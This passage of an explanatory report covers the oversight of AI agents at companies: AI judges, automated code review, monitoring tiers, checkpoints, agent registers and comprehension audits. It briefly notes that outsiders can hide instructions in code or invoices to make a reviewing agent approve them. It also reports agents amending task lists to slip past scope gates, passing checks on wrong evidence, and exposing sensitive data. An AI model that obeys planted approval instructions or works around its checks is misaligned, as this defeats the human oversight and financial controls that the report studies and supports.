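The company would then estimate that about 200 runs a day are wrong and that the judge catches 90% of them. Because this estimate rests on only five errors found among the unflagged runs, the true share caught could be anywhere from about 80% to 97%. The company could not have made even this rough estimate from the alerts alone.

The correction is only as accurate as the labels people provide. If reviewers overlooked 30% of the errors among the unflagged runs, as people did with rare targets in baggage scans, the judge would be missing about 27 errors a day, not the estimated 19. The company also has to collect new labels whenever it changes the judge's model or instructions.

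### Should agents replace human code review?

Some software engineers think people should stop reviewing most code. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) made this case in June, citing research at Microsoft that found reviewers rarely catch deep logical bugs. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and a change often waits more than a day for comments. Monperrus argues that when an agent has written the code, reviewers tend to approve whatever looks right and passes its tests, so review delays the change and gives the company very little assurance.

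A reviewing agent can read the whole file, its tests and its history, then fix what it finds and run the tests again. Monperrus proposes that an independent agent review most changes. People would handle the changes that the agent flags as uncertain, along with high-risk changes, new designs and regulated code for which a named person must be accountable.

There is now strong evidence that hurried human approval achieves little. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each used a coding agent that regularly asked permission to run commands. At one point the researchers replaced a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

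In 800 cases the check blocked a command that the tester had approved, while the tester refused a command that the check allowed in only six cases. Requiring both to approve each command would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to just 89.6%.

However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less to lose because they weren't working on their own code. Approving a command mid-task is also different from reading a finished change. In ordinary use of Claude Code, people reject only 3% of individual commands but 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they pay more attention when the question is worth their time. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

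The evidence that agents review code well enough to replace human reviewers is weaker. Monperrus reports no new experiment and relies on benchmarks in which agents fix known bugs, and on studies that found automated review comments comparable to people's. If people rarely catch deep bugs, as the paper says, matching human reviewers is a low standard. The software company that He and colleagues studied moved a long way towards automated review without a jump in reverts, but counting reverts misses gradual damage.

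#### Shared blind spots

Monperrus acknowledges that a reviewing agent may share the coding agent's blind spots, and suggests that several agents using different models should all have to approve a change.

How much a second judge helps depends on how often the two judges miss the same errors. If each misses 10% of the 200 daily errors and their misses are unrelated, only two errors will get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.42, the figure that *Agreement Overstates Evidence* gives for leading models' errors, about ten will get past both, compared with 20 for one judge. But because either judge can block a run, false alarms could nearly double, from 990 a day to about 1,930.

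#### No independent standard

An agent reviewing work needs something independent to compare it with, and may not have it. If a coding agent misreads a request and also writes the tests, the tests will be based on the same misreading. A second agent that sees the code and the tests, but not the request, will find that the code and tests agree.

Monperrus would leave people in charge of changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen, but those changes are hard to identify. The agent that broke the unwritten rule about separate website accounts had no reason to be uncertain, so a system that escalates only when an agent is uncertain would have missed the violation.

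An outsider who submits code can also hide instructions in it for the reviewing agent to approve it, and nobody has a complete defence against this, as Monperrus notes. Invoices come from outsiders too and could carry similar instructions, so a company would be unwise to let an AI judge be the only check on a large payment.

#### Lost understanding

Code review also teaches people how the system works. Monperrus expects agents to teach this better by explaining each change in writing, and suggests pair programming and mentoring to replace the informal exchange that review now provides.

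An explanation on file doesn't mean that anyone has read it. The loss of understanding would matter most for the hardest changes, which Monperrus reserves for people, because the people deciding on them would have read much less of the surrounding code than reviewers do now. Pair programming might make up for this, but it uses some of the time that ending review was supposed to save.

Monperrus's proposal seems reasonable for routine changes with good tests that the coding agent didn't write, as long as people keep reviewing a random sample. The case for it is much weaker for work without such tests, which includes most work outside software.

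### Whether companies let automated checks decide

Companies may have become more cautious about replacing human approval with automated checks during the summer of 2026. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on two surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat. In July, 75% of respondents whose organisations used autonomous agents said their organisations already let some changes to live systems go ahead on automated checks alone, or were building towards it within a year. In August the share was 56%. The share who expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

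The 56% consists of 32% who already allowed such changes, for particular low-risk agents or changes, and 24% who were still working towards allowing them. Much of the figure therefore reflects plans, which are easier to revise than systems already in use.

The fall may also come partly from who answered. The two surveys drew on separate groups of VentureBeat's readers and panel members who chose to take part, and the August survey had only 140 respondents. More of them had the final say over buying AI than in July, but Plumb points out that the share fell among those people too, from 88% to 61%. The two groups also seem to have differed in other ways, since use of OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59%, an extraordinary change for large companies to make in a month.

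Respondents had some reason to be wary of automated checks. Among those whose organisations tested agents before release, 61% said at least one agent or AI feature had passed its tests and then failed in front of customers during the previous year. This isn't a failure rate, since a company that releases hundreds of agents would probably have at least one such failure even with good tests. When asked which kind of reliability spending would grow most over the next year, 30% of the August respondents named human review, 26% tools for observing agents in use and 21% automated evaluation.

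## How can an organisation arrange the work so that it can be checked?

Besides adding reviewers and improving automated checks, an organisation can change how it arranges the work itself: who is responsible for each agent, where a run has to stop for a check, which actions it can undo and how many agents it starts.

There is less evidence about these choices than about reviewers or AI judges. None of the works discussed here compares a company's error rate before and after it made one of these changes. The closest is He and colleagues' study of a software company, which uses records from before and after a change, but that change was a productivity target, followed by more automated review.

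### A register with a named owner for each agent

*Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on control and accountability in AI, points out that an agent stores its instruction but not the purpose behind it, and keeps running after the person responsible has moved on. Suppose a clerk set up the matching agent when the company's orders never expired, and then left. When the company starts renewing its orders every year, nobody may realise that the agent's search needs to change.

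An organisation can keep a register of every agent and the person responsible for it. *Who Can Say No?* proposes that each agent have a named owner, a one-line purpose written by that owner, no more permissions than the purpose requires, and a date on which it stops unless someone renews it. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), which is about smaller companies, recommends a business owner, a technical owner and a risk class. For the matching agent, the two owners could be the accounts manager, who knows which orders are valid, and the engineer who can change the search.

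Agents also need their own accounts in the company's systems. *The Integrator Advantage* cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 68% of organisations could not clearly tell agents' activity from people's. Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, report that agents usually run with the access rights of whoever created them. One healthcare professional told them that a person not allowed to see patient records could get to those records through an agent built by a colleague who was. Because many copies of one agent may run at once, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a separate identifier for each copy.

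Elsayed and Jones interviewed ten practitioners, who almost all thought an inventory of agents had to come first. One said, "You have to start with a catalog, because the rest is very complex." Elsayed and Jones work at Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, and the company's experts took part. The interviews are reasonable evidence of what practitioners want, but they don't show that an inventory reduces errors.

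Many organisations haven't settled who is responsible even for monitoring AI. Cisco's *Splunk State of Observability 2026*, published in October 2026, surveyed 2,050 people in IT operations and engineering across ten countries. According to Infosecurity Magazine, 38% said their organisation hadn't clearly defined who owned AI monitoring, and 42% said their main difficulty was that a different team was responsible for it. Cisco owns Splunk, which sells monitoring software, so it has an interest in alarming results.

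Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (2026) gives the example of an agent stuck in a loop that sends thousands of requests a minute to an internal system. The engineers see a performance fault and the security team sees what looks like an attack, so both may investigate it, or each may leave it to the other.

A register takes work to maintain. If 1,000 agents each need renewing once a year and a proper renewal takes 15 minutes, that is 250 hours a year. Useful work will also be interrupted when agents stop because someone forgot to renew them. The greater risk is that the listed owners don't oversee their agents. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) calls for an owner with "genuine accountability", which a manager can hardly have for 400 agents she has never looked at.

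### More monitoring where mistakes do more harm

Once an organisation knows which agents it has, it can decide which to watch most closely. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) say that engineering budgets currently drive this decision, which they compare to a hospital choosing which patients to monitor by the price of the sensors. In July they proposed tiers of monitoring based on each deployment's risk, so that an agent running compliance checks on loan applications gets far more attention than one summarising meeting notes.

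Tiers address the cost of monitoring everything. Srikumar and Nguyen expect that a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities and pull their credit histories would find it impractically expensive to record every model call, reasoning step and tool call. Help Net Security reports that 57% of organisations in the Splunk survey already spent more on monitoring than on the infrastructure they monitored.

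Investigators are much worse at finding the faulty step when a trace lacks the agents' inputs, so a company that keeps less detailed records for its low-risk agents has to accept that it may never learn why some of their runs failed. This seems acceptable for agents that write meeting notes.

A company can also set tiers wrongly if it considers only the harm from a single run. It might put invoice matching in a low tier because a $400 overpayment looks minor. But 45 such overpayments a month would cost $18,000, so the tier should reflect how many runs could share a fault as well as how bad one failure would be.

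Srikumar and Nguyen agree that organisations should restrict what agents can do, but argue that they also need to watch them, because restrictions work only against failures that somebody has predicted. They draw on cybersecurity, where companies record a sample of network traffic and concentrate on the riskiest parts. The comparison makes monitoring agents in tiers according to risk plausible, but isn't evidence of how well it works.

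### Checkpoints between steps

A checkpoint is a place where a run must pass a check before it can continue. It is most useful where errors are easy to detect and would be hard to correct later. In the invoice workflow, it belongs between the approval agent and the payment agent. Redoing the work before payment costs a few cents of computing, but after payment the company has to ask a supplier for its money back.

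The checkpoint could run several fixed tests:

| Test before payment | Error it would catch |
|---|---|
| Was the order in force on the invoice date? | The $400 overpayment |
| Does the quantity fit what remains on the order? | Many misread quantities |
| Has the company already paid this invoice number? | A double payment |
| Do the bank details match the supplier's file? | Money sent to the wrong account |

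In the earlier example, the matching agent used an expired order in 60 of the month's 3,000 runs, and 45 of those payments were wrong. The date test would hold all 60 for a clerk to check. At six minutes each, the checks would take six hours and cost $240 at $40 an hour. They would prevent $18,000 of overpayments if each wrong payment was $400 too high. The month's other 15 wrong payments would pass the date test, though another test might stop them.

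Like an AI judge, the checkpoint needs its own source for the order's dates, such as the file of signed contracts. It will still fail if nobody has filed the new contract.

#### How often to check

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) worked out where to put checkpoints when a person supervises one agent through a long task. They first watched eight people supervise an agent. When the final result was wrong, people usually went back to the beginning, inspected each step until they found the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the rest. A longer gap between checks leaves more steps to inspect and redo.

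Their model adds up the expected time for all of this and finds the checkpoints that minimise it. In one five-step example, the first two steps are right 70% of the time and the others 85% to 90%. After the first step, the best plan is to check after steps two and three, then let the agent finish the last two steps before checking again.

In an experiment with 48 people, checkpoints chosen this way reduced task completion time by 13.5% compared with checking only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. The agents were simulated, and their accuracy was fixed in advance. With more accurate agents, more of the intermediate checks would find no errors, so the best plan would have fewer checks.

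#### What happens when nobody checks

Checking along the way matters more when each task builds on earlier work. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten AI models 280 chains of 20 programming requests, taken from the histories of real Python projects. Each request built on the code the agent had left after the previous one. The models completed about 95% of requests when they started from correct code, but only 51% of chains ended with code that passed every test.

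Some of that difference is arithmetic, since 20 independent requests, each with a 95% chance of success, would all succeed only 36% of the time. A better comparison uses the same requests with different starting code. Agents failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often when they started from code containing an unnoticed mistake than from the human developers' code.

Cuadron and Gupta then told the agents "verification failed" after each failed request and gave them one attempt to repair it. Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 points depending on the model. Once an agent had repaired a mistake, it did no worse on the next request than if the mistake had never happened. But each chain needed 47 to 294 more calls to the model, and the share of chains in which an agent broke something that had worked rose by 3 to 9 points.

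For the two models tested, naming the failed tests once achieved about as much as three rounds of feedback that didn't name them. A checkpoint that reports "order expired on 31 May" should therefore be more useful than one that only rejects the invoice.

The verdicts in this experiment came from hidden tests based on the developers' own, which most companies don't have. The agents couldn't supply the verdicts themselves, because the models were right only 53% of the time when asked whether a finished piece of code was correct. However, the checks didn't have to be perfect, since wrongly rejecting one in ten correct pieces of work reduced completion by at most two points.

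#### Checks that pass the wrong thing

A step can meet its own requirements and still send the run in the wrong direction. *Pay for the Fault, Not the Flow* (2026) describes an agent that was required to name certain images. It met the requirement when it named two images based on wrong evidence, but failed it when it later answered correctly that no image qualified. A checkpoint that required the matching agent to supply an order number would have the same flaw, because it would accept the expired order and reject an honest report that no valid order existed.

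People can also loosen checkpoints as they use them. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) describes a six-stage coding process in which work must pass a gate before the next stage can start. Planning documents pass when the user approves them in words. Changes outside the declared scope are supposed to stop the round, but the coordinating agents amended the task list midway, and the users approved the amendments, although the process had no rule for this. The scope check also couldn't detect changes outside one folder.

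### The cost of approving everything

Checking each finished invoice once would take less time than having a person approve every step. Approving every step would mean 15,000 approvals a month. At two minutes each, these would take 500 hours, which is the work of more than three full-time clerks and would cost $20,000 in wages. Checking each finished invoice for six minutes would take 300 hours.

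In TechTarget's *Controlling AI models is harder than building them*, Gartner analyst Tori Paulman calls a "human approval factory" an expensive bottleneck, where people spend their time reviewing, escalating and correcting agents instead of doing more valuable work. One participant in the study by Zhou and colleagues similarly said they would rather do a task unaided than check each of the agent's steps.

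Paulman gives no figures, but the evidence on attention supports her. People who approve thousands of correct steps soon approve almost anything, so the company could pay for 500 hours and get little protection. She says regulation and unusual cases make it difficult to remove people altogether, and advises companies to break workflows into parts, decide who may take which decisions, and define what supervisors do.

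For the air-filter company, that might mean software approves payments that pass all the tests, a clerk handles those that fail, and the accounts manager approves any payment above $10,000. People would also keep checking a random sample of the payments that passed.

### Actions that can be undone

Since no check catches everything, it helps to be able to repair the errors that get through. *SHIELDA* (2025), a scheme for handling errors in agents' workflows, recommends checkpoints after critical tasks, along with saved snapshots and a way to roll back. The company could also hold approved payments for two days. A reviewer who found an expired order in that time could cancel the payment and search the queue for others like it.

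Engineering teams already seem to choose agents' work partly by how easily a mistake can be reversed and how much damage it would do. In the Splunk survey, agents commonly adjusted the thresholds for system alerts. Writing new code was the least common job, and about a quarter of respondents never gave it to an agent. Help Net Security's explanation is that someone can reverse a bad threshold in a minute, whereas bad code in a live system does more damage, but other explanations are possible.

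Holding payments may annoy suppliers or lose early-payment discounts. It also helps only if someone finds the error before the payment goes out. The company took six weeks to notice the $400, so a two-day delay without a check would have made no difference.

Other actions can't be undone. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March before anyone caught it. Restoring the right permissions would not undo the exposure. An organisation should check such actions beforehand or not give the agent permission to take them.

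### Matching the number of agents to the reviewers

All these arrangements weaken if the fleet keeps growing and the number of reviewers doesn't. An organisation can prevent this by deciding how much of the work people must check, then rearranging the coverage formula to find how many agents it can run:

agents = reviewer hours ÷ (outputs per agent × hours per review × required coverage)

In the earlier example, ten reviewers with a combined 80 hours a day could check 4% of the work of 1,000 agents. In the same time, they could check 10% of the work of 400 agents, or all the work of only 40.

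Risk tiers make the limit less severe. Suppose the company checks all the work of 20 high-risk agents, which takes 40 hours a day. If it checks 2% of the other agents' work, its remaining 40 hours of review time are enough for 1,000 more agents. Each additional high-risk agent would take as much review time as 50 ordinary ones, which gives managers a reason to ask whether it is worth adding.

Limiting only the number of agents would be easy to evade, since a team could give each agent more work. An organisation would do better to limit outputs, or to require any team that wants a new agent to show who will review its work. Strict limits may also encourage staff to set up agents without registering them. Expiry dates help because every unused agent that stops frees some review time.

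The limit could greatly reduce output. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. If managers had let output grow only as fast as the number of reviewers, they would have given up about half of the later volume. This might have prevented slow damage to the code, but the available measures showed no sudden drop in quality that would have justified the lost output.

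### Comprehension audits

A company can have enough reviewers and still lose track of what its agents have built. Bodkin and colleagues propose audits for AI laboratories that would test whether the people responsible for the work understand it, and would stop releases if they don't.

Auditors, preferably from outside the laboratory, choose a piece of work at random or because it looks risky. They study the code, results and records before telling the team. They then call a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes at short notice and ask the people responsible to explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. The team may use AI tools to find and display material, but not to analyse it or produce answers.

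At least one person must be able to answer for each important part. Nobody has to explain a model's behaviour beyond what the field already understands. If the team fails, the laboratory must pause the release of every system that depends on the work, including for internal use, until the team has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit's permission to release is suspended and it must withdraw affected releases. Teams can appeal, but the restrictions normally stay in place during the appeal.

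In a fictional example in the paper, a team has built software that runs experiments and promotes the best-scoring version of a model. The team leader says the software excludes experiments that stop early, but the code fills in their missing scores with the median of the completed ones, so it could promote a version from an unfinished experiment. Nobody in the meeting knows whether this has happened. The team fails, even though people had reviewed every pull request.

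Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of 22 audits, enough for a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if a tenth of the work would fail. The pilot would take two auditors about three months, or roughly 1,000 hours in total, plus about 150 hours of laboratory staff time, not counting onboarding and access to systems. At about 45 auditor hours per audit, an organisation could audit only a tiny share of its work and would have to rely on the threat of an audit to influence the rest.

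One objection is that auditors who depend on a laboratory for income or access may hesitate to fail it. Bodkin and colleagues would prefer mandatory audits in which the laboratory doesn't choose the auditor. Another objection is that staff will cram before the meeting or be blamed for systems nobody could fully control. The short notice is meant to prevent cramming, and the rules forbid punishing individuals for a failed audit. A laboratory in a close race would still have a reason to weaken the process, and the proposal can't fully prevent this without outside regulation.

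The method is also untested. Bodkin and colleagues call their grading rules immature and say qualified auditors are scarce. The pilot would not stop any releases, so it could not show whether a laboratory would accept a halt that cost it money. If the pilot found no problems, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work well or the audits were ineffective.

An audit also tests understanding, which is not the same as correctness. In the paper's other fictional example, a team passes despite a flawed analysis because the engineer understands what he did and can discuss its limits when questioned. Accounts departments could use the same idea in a form that takes much less work. An auditor could ask the matching agent's owner to explain, without AI help, what the agent does when a supplier has two orders on file. If she didn't know, the company would have a reason to check the agent's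 work before paying the next invoice.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding what the systems can and can't do. Bodkin and colleagues note that the Act doesn't clearly specify how much understanding is enough. It also doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, so a company could probably use checkpoints and risk tiers as part of its oversight.

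These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. An agent that matches invoices for air filters would probably not count as high-risk.
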